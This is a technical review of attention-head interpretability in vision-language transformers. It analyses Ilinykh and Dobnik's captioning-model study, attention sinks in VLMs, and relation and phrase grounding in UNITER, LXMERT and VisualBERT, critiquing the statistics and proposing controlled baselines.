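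The comparison pairs heads that have the same number in different layers. This numbering is arbitrary, because head 2 of layer 1 has no special relationship to head 2 of layer 2. Two layers could therefore contain the same eight patterns in a different order and still look dissimilar. Deeper layers could look similar because most of their heads concentrate on the same few conspicuous objects, so almost any pairing would give a similar result. Matching each head to the most similar head in the next layer would distinguish between these possibilities.

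### Matching links to captions

The human captions come into use in a further test. If the last layers prepare the image for a caption, Ilinykh and Dobnik reasoned, their links should join things that the caption mentions, such as the cows and the building in "two cows outside … near a building". MSCOCO doesn't record which region each noun refers to, so they had to match nouns and regions automatically. For each head and each region that receives attention (the target), the procedure is as follows:

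1. Ignore the target if more than 30 of the 36 regions link to it, since such links reveal little about any particular pair.
2. Sort the regions that link to the target (the sources) into three clusters by label. Continue only if at least nine of them, a quarter of all 36 regions, fall in one cluster and the target belongs to another.
3. Extract the noun phrases from the caption. Drop phrases about position, such as "the left" or "the top", and remove numerals and words like "the", but keep adjectives.
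4. Compare every phrase with the labels of the nine sources, this time including attributes. Assign the nine to the phrase that best matches any one of their labels, provided the match scores above 0.6.
5. Match the target's own label to a phrase in the same way, again with a score above 0.6.
6. Count the target as a success if the two phrases are different.

The scores come from BERTScore, which compares two phrases using a language model's vectors for their words. For each word in the noun phrase, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any word in the label, then averages these values to get recall. It computes precision the same way, matching each word in the label to the noun phrase. The final score is F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

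Suppose many regions link to "white cow", and nine of them, with labels such as "building", "window" and "door", form a cluster. The target succeeds because "white cow" matches one noun phrase and "building" matches another; only one of the nine labels had to match. The target contributes 9/36, or 25%, to the head's average over all targets and images.

Links in deeper layers matched the captions better than those in the first layer. The article shows this in a heat map whose colours stop at 10% and gives no averages for each layer, so the size of the difference is unclear. Several heads in deeper layers have almost no matches. Ilinykh and Dobnik suggest that these heads may link objects that would appear together in a different caption. For example, someone could describe a picture of a cat eating a banana by mentioning the cat and the white floor. That is possible, but if any missing match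 can be explained by a caption nobody wrote, no result could count against the hypothesis. MSCOCO provides five captions for each picture, so a partial check would be to test whether heads that fail on one caption succeed on another.

The test's design also favours deeper layers, because it accepts only links between different clusters. The first experiment had already found more of those in deeper layers (59% of the attention in the last layer, against 50% in the first). How narrowly a layer attends may also affect the result. The softmax gives every pair of regions some weight, and the article doesn't state how much counts as a link. With a low cut-off, a first-layer head that attends weakly to everything would lose most of its targets at step 1. Scoring each picture against a different picture's caption would measure how much of the deeper layers' lead comes from these filters, because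 the filters would stay the same but the caption would no longer match the picture.

The two illustrated photographs fit the hypothesis only loosely. The article names six objects that the last layer links to the cow or the motorcycle. The caption printed with the cow mentions the building but not the trees, and the motorcycle's caption does not mention the man, the door or the traffic light.

### Does language shape the visual layers?

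Ilinykh and Dobnik interpret the caption result as an indirect effect of language on the visual layers. They propose that this happens through backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's parameters after an error. When the model predicts a wrong word, the correction starts at the output, passes through the decoder's attention to the image regions, and then goes through the encoder from layer 6 to layer 1. Words therefore change the encoder's query and key matrices without ever entering the encoder. They call their evidence preliminary. In the seminar slides *On the Interplay between Language and Vision in Transformers*, Ilinykh (2022) states more firmly that knowledge from language "affects learning in deeper layers".

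The claim is true in a weak sense, because captions were the encoder's only training signal and so shaped all of its attention. But this applies equally to the first and last layers, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Deeper layers may link particular objects *because* captions mention them together. But the captions and the model's links might also involve the same objects for separate reasons. People usually write about large objects near the middle of a photograph, and an encoder trained to classify scenes might also concentrate on those objects in its last layers. Its links would then match the captions even though language played no part in forming them.

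One way to test the language explanation would be to train the same encoder on the same regions without captions, for example by having it reconstruct the vector of a hidden region, and then run the caption test on it. If its deeper layers matched captions just as well, the explanation would lose most of its support. Language would still have some influence on this encoder, because its detector was trained on object names that people wrote for Visual Genome.

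Researchers could also compare models trained on different kinds of captions, instead of using a caption-free model. Ilinykh and Dobnik note that MSCOCO's instructions asked people to describe the whole picture in a sentence, which is why a caption mentions a cat eating a banana rather than the cat's paws and tail. If one copy of the model learned from captions about parts and another from captions about scenes, the language explanation predicts that their last-layer links would differ accordingly. Testing that explanation requires some comparison of this kind, which the study doesn't include.

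The same authors did make a comparison for the text side of the model. Ilinykh and Dobnik (2021), in *How Vision Affects Language*, compared its attention between caption words with that of distilgpt-2, a language model trained only on text, using the same captions for both. The captioning model attended more to earlier nouns, while distilgpt-2 attended mostly to the words just before the one it was predicting. Images may be the reason, but distilgpt-2 also learned from web pages instead of captions and has 12 heads per layer instead of eight. A comparison for the image encoder would have to control such differences more closely. (Their next study, Ilinykh and Dobnik (2022), in *Attention as Grounding*, turned to attention between words and regions.)

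In the captioning model, linked objects are farther apart in the last layer than in the first, and there is some evidence that this kind of shift doesn't require language. Ilinykh describes a similar trend in the vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which learned to classify images without captions. Its early heads attend over a range of distances, while its later heads mostly attend to distant positions. A shift from near to far can therefore come from depth or from the demands of a purely visual task.

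The thesis also goes further than the original article by treating the caption result as a sign that the model selects which objects to describe. The test can't support this, because it matched the links to captions that people had written. A link between the cow and the building might predict what a person would mention without predicting what the model would.

### The same model with patches

All of these results depend on a detector that has already divided the picture into objects and parts. To find out whether this matters, Ilinykh and Dobnik trained the captioning model again from scratch, using patches instead of detected objects. They cut each image into a 6 by 6 grid, giving 36 positions as before, and used a fixed ResNet-101 network to turn each square into a vector. They kept the same two training stages and the same kind of captions, and still gave the model the relative positions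 of the squares.

Patches have no labels, so Ilinykh and Dobnik could not compute a same-cluster share or run the caption test. They compared only the distances between linked positions. They measured the differences with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Distances compared | Cohen's *d* |
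|---|---|
| Patches, first layer and last layer | 0.082 |
| Regions, first layer and last layer | 0.402 |
| Patches in the first layer, regions in the first layer | 0.030 |
| Patches in the last layer, regions in the first layer | 0.039 |
| Patches in the first layer, regions in the last layer | 0.489 |
| Patches in the last layer, regions in the last layer | 0.422 |

The distances hardly change between the first and last layers with patches, and change about five times as much with regions, though that change is still modest. The patch model's first and last layers both resemble the region model's first layer, and only the region model's last layer differs. The article concludes that regions, which carry information about what the objects are, let the model progress from local to global relations, and that patches don't.

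Both models learned from captions, but only one shows the shift in distance. So caption training is not enough to produce that shift, at least with this grid. It could still influence which objects the last layer links, but the patch experiment didn't measure that.

It is less certain that regions work better because they carry meaning, since the two models' inputs differ in shape as well as in content. Detected boxes can overlap, so the centre of a box around a cow's leg can lie very close to the centre of the box around the cow. The patch model's grid squares don't overlap, and in an image 600 pixels wide the centres of neighbouring squares in a row are 100 pixels apart, so the model can form fewer of the very short links that are common in the region model's first layer. The detector had also trained on Visual Genome's objects and attributes, so its vectors may just be better. One could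 separate these factors by giving the model boxes of the detector's sizes at random places, or by computing the patch vectors with the detector's own network. The article also gives no caption scores for the patch model, so it is hard to rule out that this model learned less well.

Attention can also shift to different content while the distance stays the same. A patch on a cow's back might attend to another part of the cow in the first layer and to a fence equally far away in the last. The experiment would not detect this change, although the region results suggest that such changes occur.

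The 2021 study is weak evidence about present VLMs, most of which use patches. Its pattern of parts in early layers and scenes in later ones may not carry over, since the one experiment with patches found almost no change in distance across layers. But present models could still have the pattern, because that experiment used a 6 by 6 grid and fixed features, while a LLaVA model with 576 patches has 16 times as many and its vision encoder learns its own features. In Qwen2.5-VL, some layers restrict attention to a small window, which also affects the distance between linked patches, so comparing its layers would partly measure that design choice.

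A patch-based encoder also has to combine information from the parts of each object, which the detector did for the captioning model. When the captioning model's first layer linked "long tail" to "white cow", each was already a single position with its own vector. In a patch model, the cow may be spread over dozens of positions, and some of the attention among them has to gather information about the cow before any layer can relate the whole cow to its tail or to a fence. If someone labeled those patches and computed a same-cluster share, much of it could come from one part of the cow attending to another.

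## Chance, distance and appearance as rival explanations

A same-cluster share of 50% doesn't show that meaning guides half of a layer's attention, because a head can reach that share without distinguishing related objects from unrelated ones. The clusters may be so large that most links would fall inside one by chance. The head may tend to link boxes that are close together or look alike, or it may send nearly all its attention to a single object. The figures in *What Does a Language-And-Vision Transformer See* are detailed enough to check some of these possibilities, but they don't settle any of them.

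### What even attention would score

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over *N* objects, so that each receives a weight of 1/*N*. An object whose cluster has *nₖ* members then places *nₖ*/*N* of its weight inside that cluster. The cluster contains *nₖ* such objects, which together contribute *nₖ*²/*N*. Adding up the clusters and dividing by the total weight in the image, which is *N*, gives the base rate:

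$$b=\sum_{k}\left(\frac{n_k}{N}\right)^2$$

For 36 objects in three clusters, the result depends heavily on how equal the clusters are:

| Cluster sizes | Base rate |
|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12 | 33% |
| 18, 12, 6 | 39% |
| 24, 8, 4 | 51% |
| 28, 4, 4 | 63% |

The first layer's average of 50% is well above chance if the clusters are equal in size, but at chance if the typical sizes are 24, 8 and 4. Ilinykh and Dobnik don't report the sizes. K-means doesn't force clusters to be equal, and a detector that finds a dozen parts of one motorcycle will often produce a dominant cluster. Their code and data are public, so calculating the chance level from the actual sizes should be fairly easy.

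Two of the reported figures are informative even without the base rate. With three clusters, the base rate is at least one third, so the worst head, at 33%, does no better than attention spread evenly, whatever the cluster sizes. The best head's 62% would match even attention only if the typical photograph had clusters about as lopsided as 28, 4 and 4, which seems unlikely.

The base rate also can't explain differences between heads, because all 48 heads processed the same photographs with the same clusters and so have the same base rate. Something else must account for the fall from 50% in the first layer to 41% in the last.

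One candidate is attention from a region to itself, which the formula counts as attention within a cluster. Even attention puts only 1/36 of the weight there. A head that gave 20% to the region itself and spread the rest evenly over the other 35 would score 45% with equal clusters, 12 points above the base rate, without linking any related objects. A modest decline in self-attention could therefore produce the whole nine-point fall. Leaving these pairs out is simple, and changes the base rate to

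$$b'=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k(n_k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

which is 31% for equal clusters and 49% for sizes 24, 8 and 4.

### What a count of links measures

Besides adding up weights, Ilinykh and Dobnik counted links. The first layer has 3,439,620 links within clusters and 3,773,134 between them, and the last layer has 600,233 and 888,103. The share of links within clusters is therefore 48% in the first layer and 40% in the last, close to the 50% and 41% they found by adding up weights.

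It is unclear what this count includes, so it may not be the independent support it appears to be. Softmax gives every pair some weight, so without a cut-off each layer should have 5,000 × 8 × 36 × 36 links, or about 52 million. Any cut-off must have been extremely low, because the median weight of the counted links in the first layer is about 8 × 10⁻²² within clusters and 1 × 10⁻²³ between them. More than half of these links carry practically no information. The cut-off may just have been the computer's numerical precision, since standard single-precision arithmetic stores anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ as zero. In the last layer, both medians are 1.0.

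The weights leaving a region add up to 1 in each head, so 36 regions, eight heads and 5,000 images give each layer a total weight of 1.44 million. If the counted links held all of that weight, the 7.2 million links in the first layer would average 0.20 each, and the 1.5 million in the last would average 0.97. The article reports averages of about 0.2 and nearly 1.0, so the counted links hold nearly all the attention. Each region therefore has about five of these links per head in the first layer but only about one in the last.

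The five weights are very unequal. First-layer weights have a standard deviation of 0.406 within clusters and 0.384 between them. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.2 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.4, and only if every number is either 0 or 1. About one link in five must therefore have a weight near 1, while the other four have weights near 0. So a region in the first layer usually gives most of its weight to one target, much as it does in the last layer.

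The article reports a very large difference in strength between the layers, with Cohen's *d* of 2.4 to 2.7. Much of it seems to come from near-zero links that are counted in the first layer but not in the last.

Within a layer, links between cluster mates are hardly stronger than other links, with an effect size of only 0.073 in the first layer and 0.042 in the last. This comparison includes only the links that were counted, so it can't show that relatedness makes no difference. If nearly all weights are close to 0 or 1, relatedness would affect which pairs a head links strongly. Detecting that effect requires comparing the share of available pairs that are strongly linked within clusters with the share between clusters, which again requires the cluster sizes.

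### Distance

Objects in the same cluster also tend to be close together. Ilinykh and Dobnik measured the distance between the centres of linked boxes:

| Layer | Median distance, same cluster | Median distance, different clusters | Cohen's *d* between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 203 pixels | 295 pixels | 0.423 |
| Last | 318 pixels | 352 pixels | 0.182 |

Links within clusters are shorter than links between them in both layers. Both kinds get longer with depth, with an effect size of 0.494 within clusters and 0.292 between them. The article concludes that the first layer learns to associate closeness with similarity in meaning. In his seminar slides, Ilinykh adds that the model "seems to understand" that objects close to each other must be semantically similar.

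Related things are often close together in the photographs, as a cow's leg is to the cow, whether or not any attention head links them. The article reports distances only for linked pairs, so there is nothing to compare the 203-pixel figure with. If all pairs of cluster mates in these photographs, linked or not, are typically about 200 pixels apart, the first layer isn't selecting nearby ones.

Self-links, which connect a region to itself, may exaggerate the pattern. The article's definition of a link allows them, and they always have distance zero and stay within one cluster, so they can shorten the distances only in the same-cluster group. In the first layer, more than 500,000 same-cluster links fall in the shortest range of distances, around 50 pixels, compared with fewer than 250,000 links between clusters. In the last layer, fewer than 50,000 same-cluster links fall in that range. Some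 of this drop could be due to regions that stop attending to themselves.

Distance alone could also produce the decline in the same-cluster share. Suppose that 60% of nearby pairs share a cluster but only 35% of distant pairs do, and that meaning has no effect on any head's attention. A first layer that places 60% of its weight on nearby objects would have a same-cluster share of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%. A last layer that places 24% of its weight nearby would have a share of 0.24 × 60% + 0.76 × 35% = 41%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the reported averages exactly, and the distances reported in the article show that attention does move outwards.

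#### Position in the attention formula

The captioning model also uses position by design. Herdade and colleagues took the method from earlier work on object detection, which assumed that two boxes have a stronger relationship if they are close together and similar in size. For a box *m* with centre (*xₘ*, *yₘ*), width *wₘ* and height *hₘ*, and a second box *n*, the encoder computes four numbers:

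$$\lambda(m,n)=\left(\log\frac{|x_m-x_n|}{w_m},\ \log\frac{|y_m-y_n|}{h_m},\ \log\frac{w_n}{w_m},\ \log\frac{h_n}{h_m}\right)$$

It expands these into a longer vector using sine and cosine functions, written Emb, and multiplies that by a learned vector *W_G*. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\omega_G^{mn}=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{Emb}(\lambda)\,W_G\big)$$

This is the learned factor that adjusts the ordinary score, ω*_A*:

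$$\omega^{mn}=\frac{\omega_G^{mn}\exp(\omega_A^{mn})}{\sum_{l}\omega_G^{ml}\exp(\omega_A^{ml})}$$

Suppose the tail's box is 30 pixels wide and 80 high, the cow's is 240 by 160, and their centres are 100 pixels apart horizontally and 20 vertically. From tail to cow, the four numbers are (1.20, −1.39, 2.08, 0.69). From cow to tail, they are (−0.88, −2.08, −2.08, −0.69). The first list describes a much larger box close by. A head that learned to favour that pattern would link tails to cows and tires to motorcycles without using information about what the boxes contain.

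Ilinykh and Dobnik's recorded links apparently leave this factor out, so it can't directly explain their first-layer results, though the query and key matrices were trained with it. If the model relies on the factor to find neighbours, its real attention may be more local than the recorded links show.

Herdade and colleagues also trained a version without position information, which can serve as a control. It writes captions almost as well, scoring 111.0 on CIDEr-D, compared with 112.6 for the version with geometry after the same amount of training. Yahoo's *object-relation-transformer* repository appears to include a trained model of this kind. Any preference for nearby objects in that model would have to come from the contents of the boxes, for instance because overlapping boxes share pixels. If its same-cluster share fell with depth about as much as it does in the version with geometry,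 the geometric factor could hardly be the cause.

### Appearance and overlapping boxes

Ilinykh and Dobnik raise the problem of appearance themselves. They computed cosine similarities between the detector's vectors for the regions in each image. The average was 0.50 for regions in the same cluster and 0.31 for regions in different clusters. They averaged over pairs, then clusters, then images, and ignored clusters with one object. They suggest that similarity is higher within clusters because the boxes around a part and its whole often overlap, and because objects of the same kind, such as two cows, look alike. They conclude that the early layers have a visual bias as well as a semantic one. They then measured distances to see whether there is a spatial bias too.

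The difference between 0.50 and 0.31 comes from the detector and the photographs. These vectors are the captioning model's input, so the difference exists before the model's first layer processes them. In the slides, Ilinykh nonetheless describes the two figures as something "our model learns".

Appearance alone could plausibly explain the first layer's average, because a head that only matched similar vectors might equal it. If such a head multiplied each pair's cosine by 4 to compute its scores, the two average cosines would give a cluster mate a weight proportional to e^2.00, or 7.39, and any other object a weight proportional to e^1.24, or 3.46. With three equal clusters, and so 12 objects inside the cluster and 24 outside, 52% of the head's attention would stay within the cluster. This estimate is rough because real cosines vary around their averages.

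Some of these vectors are nearly identical because their boxes overlap. Herdade and colleagues discarded a box only if its intersection over union with another box was above 0.7. Intersection over union is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes, one 18 pixels to the right of the other, have an intersection over union of 82/118, or 0.69, so both can stay. They share most of their pixels and will probably get the same label.

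Intersection over union is a poor control for overlap between an object and its parts. If a leg's box lies entirely inside a cow's box and covers 5% of it, the value is only 0.05. The proportion of the smaller box that lies inside the larger one, which is 1 in this case, describes the overlap better.

Appearance is only partly a rival explanation for taxonomic links. Cows and horses look alike partly because they are the same kind of thing, so a head that links them by shape is in some sense responding to a taxonomic relation. Holding appearance constant would remove some of what a taxonomic score is meant to measure. Thematic pairs are better for separating relatedness from resemblance. A motorcycle and a traffic light look little alike, so resemblance would be unlikely to explain a head that consistently linked such pairs.

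### Attention sinks

Some attention heads direct most of their attention to the same few positions, whichever position is attending. Such a position is called an attention sink if it carries little relevant content. Sinks are useful because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, even when no position holds relevant information. In language models, the sinks are usually the start-of-sequence token and punctuation.

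In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found sinks among the image positions of large VLMs. When LLaVA-1.5 processed the word "banana", some of its attention went to the banana and some to unrelated patches. These patches, most of them in the background, also drew attention for every other word. Their vectors had extreme values in the same dimensions as the vector of the sequence's opening marker (dimensions 1415 and 2533 in the 7-billion-parameter model). Kang and colleagues classed a patch as a sink if its largest value in these dimensions was at least 20 times the typical size of its values.

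They then blocked the text from attending to the sinks, which made little difference to the model's performance, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches reduced it substantially. They also measured how much each patch added to the text's vectors, which depends on the patch's value vector as well as its attention weight. Sinks added much less than other patches. High attention to a sink is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

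Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, identify similar positions by converting each patch's vector at every layer into the word it most resembles. A patch showing a phone eventually yields "phone", while certain background patches yield the same irrelevant string, such as "kwiet", layer after layer. They argue that this method locates the misleading patches more precisely than looking for extreme values does.

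Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten current VLMs in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image position as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly. In the layer where sinks were strongest, they received between 2% and 81% of the attention within the image, depending on the model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24%, so the language model seems largely responsible for how strong the sinks are.

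Zhang and colleagues found that only one of six measures reliably identified sinks in every model that had many of them. That measure was how closely a position's key aligned with the key of the main text sink, after subtracting the average image key. In four models, they also copied the text sink's key to eight random image positions, which then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. A random key of the same length gave those positions at most 9%.

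Removing this component from the real sinks sent the attention they had received back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers attend only within a limited window, so the question often can't attend to the text sink. Image positions take its place in those layers, and their values are of ordinary size, so the model does use information from them.

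All three studies measured attention from text to image, and sinks may behave differently when one patch attends to another. There is some reason to expect a similar effect, because each position has only one key per head, and the queries of both text and later patches are compared with it. If a sink patch happened to lie on a cow, every object in the picture would appear linked to the cow. Summing the weights over the cow's patches wouldn't show that a single patch was responsible.

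#### How a shared target affects the same-cluster share

A target that everything attends to can raise the same-cluster share or lower it. If every region in an image sends all its weight to one object, the share equals the proportion of regions in that object's cluster. With clusters of 24, 8 and 4, it is 67% if the target belongs to the largest and 11% if it belongs to the smallest. More generally, if all regions distribute their attention in the same way and cluster *k* receives a proportion *Qₖ* of it, the share is

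$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,Q_k$$

This is a stricter baseline than evenly spread attention because it allows for some objects receiving more attention than others. The main subject of a photograph often has many detected parts, so its cluster is probably large. A head that always attended to the main subject could reach the best head's 62% without taking account of how two objects are related.

The third-layer head that links every displayed object to the motorcycle may work this way. Ilinykh and Dobnik recognised the problem and compared it to "null attention", a similar pattern in text models. But they describe filtering out such targets only for the caption test, and the same-cluster share seems to include them. A target with links from 25 regions would pass the filter anyway.

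The motorcycle may not be a sink in the strict sense, because it is the subject of the picture and its vector could carry much useful content. The image encoder contains no text, so an attention head with nothing to retrieve has to put its weight on some region of the image, and in Gemma-4 the regions that receive this weight aren't always empty of content. Measuring the size of the values, as Kang and colleagues did, would help to distinguish a sink from an informative object that receives a lot of attention.

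### A controlled comparison

Distance and appearance could create a large difference between related and unrelated pairs, as the invented numbers in the table illustrate. The table divides 300 pairs of distinct objects into those that are close together and look similar, and those that are far apart and look different.

| Pairs | Related | Average weight | Unrelated | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
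| Close and similar | 60 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Distant and dissimilar | 40 | 0.01 | 180 | 0.01 |
| All | 100 | 0.052 | 200 | 0.017 |

Overall, related pairs get three times as much attention on average as unrelated ones. They hold 5.2 of the 8.6 units of weight, a same-cluster share of 60%, while evenly spread attention would give 33%. But when each related pair is compared with an unrelated pair from the same row, the gap is zero in both rows. If the close related pairs had averaged 0.10 and the close unrelated ones 0.06, a gap of 0.04 would have remained in the row of close pairs, and distance and appearance could not easily have explained it.

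With real data, the best comparison keeps the source object fixed. If a tail attends to a cow, the comparison should use an unrelated box in the same photograph with about the same size, distance from the tail, overlap with it and cosine similarity to it. The unrelated box should also draw about as much attention from the other regions, to allow for attention sinks. The comparison should leave out self-links and duplicate boxes of the same object. Studies of hallucination need similar care with how late in a caption a word appears.

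Part-whole pairs will often have no match, because a cow's leg lies inside the cow's box and few unrelated objects do. If the unmatched pairs are dropped, the result no longer applies to most parts and wholes, which are the pairs in the study's first-layer examples. A matched comparison would be more informative about separate objects.

A second baseline would come from randomly shuffling the cluster labels among the regions of each image and recomputing the same-cluster share, perhaps 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps the cluster sizes and the amount of self-attention the same. If a head gives 10% of its weight to the region itself and the clusters have sizes 24, 8 and 4, the shuffled shares will average 10% + 0.90 × 49%, or 54%. But shuffling breaks the connection between labels and position, so a head that only gives more weight to neighbours would score above this baseline. A harder test would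 swap labels only between regions with similar positions and similar vectors.

An untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture and the detector's vectors produce without learning. It may be too weak a baseline, since random query and key matrices often give small scores and nearly even attention. Two artificial heads would be worth adding, one that weights objects only by distance and one that weights them only by the cosine similarity of their vectors. If a trained head's same-cluster share is no higher than theirs, there is little reason to think it tracks anything beyond distance or appearance.

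A regression can use pairs that have no exact match. For one head, a simple version is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\beta R_{ij}+\gamma_1 D_{ij}+\gamma_2 O_{ij}+\gamma_3 S_{ij}+\gamma_4 T_{j}+u_x+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

*R* is 1 for related pairs and 0 for others, *D* is distance, *O* is overlap, *S* is the cosine of the two vectors, and *T* is the average attention that object *j* gets from the other regions. *u* is a separate constant for each image *x*, so pairs are compared within the same photograph, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β estimates how much extra attention related pairs get when everything else is equal. Since the captioning model's weights are nearly all close to 0 or 1, a logistic regression that predicts which target gets most of the weight would probably fit better. Either version depends on describing distance and the other factors well. If attention falls off sharply beyond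 50 pixels, a straight line won't fit that drop, and the error may bias β.

There is less evidence than the number of links suggests, because the links aren't independent. One cow with ten detected parts produces dozens of similar links, and all 7.2 million links in the first layer come from 5,000 photographs. Resampling whole photographs instead of individual links would give a more accurate margin of error. Ilinykh and Dobnik got *p*-values of essentially zero for their distance comparisons, but with millions of links even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they rightly put more weight on effect sizes.

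Testing many heads creates false positives. With a 5% threshold, an average of 2.4 of the captioning model's 48 heads will pass even if none responds to relatedness. In a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads, about 51 would pass. A simple but strict correction is to divide the threshold by the number of heads, which gives about 0.1% for the captioning model. Researchers should also choose the most promising heads using one half of the photographs and report their scores on the other half, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. They should also choose the number of clusters before looking at the second half, since three clusters might give a striking result when four don't.

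## Scoring heads against annotated relations and phrases

Researchers can avoid clustering words by starting with pairs of objects that people have annotated as related and checking which heads connect them. An annotation such as "man wearing shirt" describes two particular boxes in one photograph, so nobody has to choose a number of clusters. A head may still connect the boxes because of how far apart they are or how they look, rather than because the objects are related.

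### Related regions in UNITER and LXMERT

Cao and colleagues took their object pairs from Visual Genome, which has about 1.5 million relations between pairs of objects. They kept the most frequent types of relation, with at most 15,000 pairs for each type. UNITER and LXMERT received the annotated boxes, extra boxes from a detector, and a short caption for one part of the picture.

For each type of relation, they looked for the head with the most attention between the two related regions, whichever way it ran. They did the same for random pairs. The table gives the average weight in the best head:

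| Relation | UNITER, related | UNITER, random | LXMERT, related | LXMERT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing | 0.311 | 0.049 | 0.230 | 0.055 |
| Holds | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| On | 0.154 | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.063 |
| Covering | 0.151 | 0.053 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| Eating | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.142 | 0.067 |
| Playing | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.062 |
| Standing in | 0.107 | 0.051 | 0.173 | 0.064 |

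Related pairs get more attention in every row of the table. In UNITER, head 1 of layer 10 is the best head for "wearing", "holds", "on" and "eating". In LXMERT, head 4 of layer 7 is the best head for four relations, and by that layer the words have already influenced the image regions. But LXMERT's best heads for "on" and "covering" are in layer 3, which processes only the image, so the caption can't have produced those links.

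"Wearing" has the strongest link in both models, and its two boxes almost always overlap. Cao and colleagues didn't match the random pairs for overlap or distance, so some of the difference could come from heads that link overlapping boxes, whatever the boxes contain.

### What a maximum over heads does

Taking the maximum attention over 144 heads can make almost any two regions look connected. Suppose each head picks one of 36 regions at random and gives it all the attention from the man. The chance that at least one head picks the shirt is 1 − (35/36)¹⁴⁴, or 98%, and the chance is the same for an unrelated object such as a lamp post. If researchers took the maximum separately for each pair, related and unrelated pairs would both score close to 1.

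The result is very different if Cao and colleagues averaged each head's score over thousands of pairs before choosing the best head. Every head in this example would then average about 0.028. They probably did average first, because they name one head for each relation and report only about 0.05 for random pairs.

Even 0.05 is higher than expected. The attention weights from each region add up to 1, so with 36 regions, a head's average weight to a randomly chosen other region can't exceed 1/35, or 0.029. Using the stronger of the two directions for each pair could at most double this limit to 0.057, and some of LXMERT's figures are higher still. This may be because the random regions came from the annotated boxes, which tend to show conspicuous objects.

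Both columns report the score of the best head, so taking the maximum didn't create the gap between related and random pairs. In the "wearing" row, UNITER's head 1 of layer 10 can't have averaged more than 0.049 for random pairs, because that is the highest average of any head. But reporting only the maximum leaves out the other 143 heads, which might show no preference for related pairs, and it allows a different head to represent each relation.

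### Classifying pairs from their attention weights

A high average is also compatible with a head that links only some of the pairs. An average of 0.311 could mean a weight of 0.9 for a third of the shirts and almost nothing for the rest. To find out how well attention separates related pairs from unrelated ones, Cao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the weights from all heads:

$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_k\left(w_k\alpha^k_{ij}+\mu_k\alpha^k_{ji}\right)$$

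Here α*ᵏᵢⱼ* is the attention weight from region *i* to region *j* in head *k*, and the classifier learns *w* and μ. (The article prints the same direction twice, which would make one of the learned numbers redundant, so this version is probably what was intended.) One classifier predicted whether two regions were related, and another predicted which relation they had. For comparison, Cao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the regions' vectors.

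| Input to the classifier | Related or not, UNITER | Related or not, LXMERT | Which relation, UNITER | Which relation, LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Attention, untrained model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Attention, trained model | 69.8% | 67.5% | 24.7% | 18.9% |
| Attention, unrelated caption | 64.7% | 64.7% | 23.6% | 18.4% |
| Detector's original vectors | 77.0% | 77.0% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
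| Vectors from the best layer | 86.4% | 87.0% | 56.6% | 69.7% |

Attention weights carry information about which regions are related. The models learned this in training, since untrained copies score at chance, and most of the information remains when the caption describes something else. But the detector's vectors predict related regions more accurately than the attention weights do, even though neither model has processed those vectors yet. The comparison favours the vectors somewhat, because they give a classifier far more numbers. Still, 70% accuracy doesn't show that attention finds relations beyond those already evident in the input.

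The vectors inside the models do better still, but the caption can supply the answer by naming the relation, as in "man wearing a red shirt". With an unrelated caption, accuracy from UNITER's last layer falls from 86.1% to 73.0%, below the accuracy from the detector's own vectors. In LXMERT's first joint layer, an unrelated caption leaves yes-or-no accuracy at 87% but cuts accuracy in identifying the kind of relation from 67.8% to 13.2%.

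### Phrases and the boxes they describe

Most later work scores attention between words and regions. Cao and colleagues did this too, using Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs with caption phrases linked to boxes by annotators. In UNITER's best head, an average of 0.285 of the attention from animal regions went to the matching phrase and 0.139 to a random one. Yet a classifier using all 144 heads could tell matching from non-matching pairs only 52% of the time across all kinds of objects. The best head can therefore show a clear average gap for one category even when the heads together barely identify matches in general.

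Li and colleagues tested VisualBERT's heads more strictly, using the same kind of annotations. For each phrase and head, they found the region that received the most attention and checked whether it was the annotated one. Their baseline always chose the region the detector was most confident about. Some heads clearly beat this baseline, and accuracy tended to rise in higher layers, although they show these results only in plots. At this point, VisualBERT had been trained on captions but not on matching phrases to boxes.

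The test ignores attention to other words, so a head can score well with only 10% of its attention on the image if most of that goes to the right box. Li and colleagues mark the heads that put less than 20% of their attention on the image, because these are accurate without attending to it much.

They also tested whether a word attends to the image region of a grammatically connected word, as when "walking" attends to the man who is walking. For every type of grammatical connection, at least one head did much better than the baseline. In one caption, the verb "teased" attended to both the man and the woman, and "by" attended to the man.

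This baseline is easy to beat because it picks the same box for every word in a caption. A head that always attended to the most prominent person would find the subjects of many verbs without any sensitivity to grammar. Comparing a head's attention from "walking" with its attention from unrelated words in the caption would be more informative.

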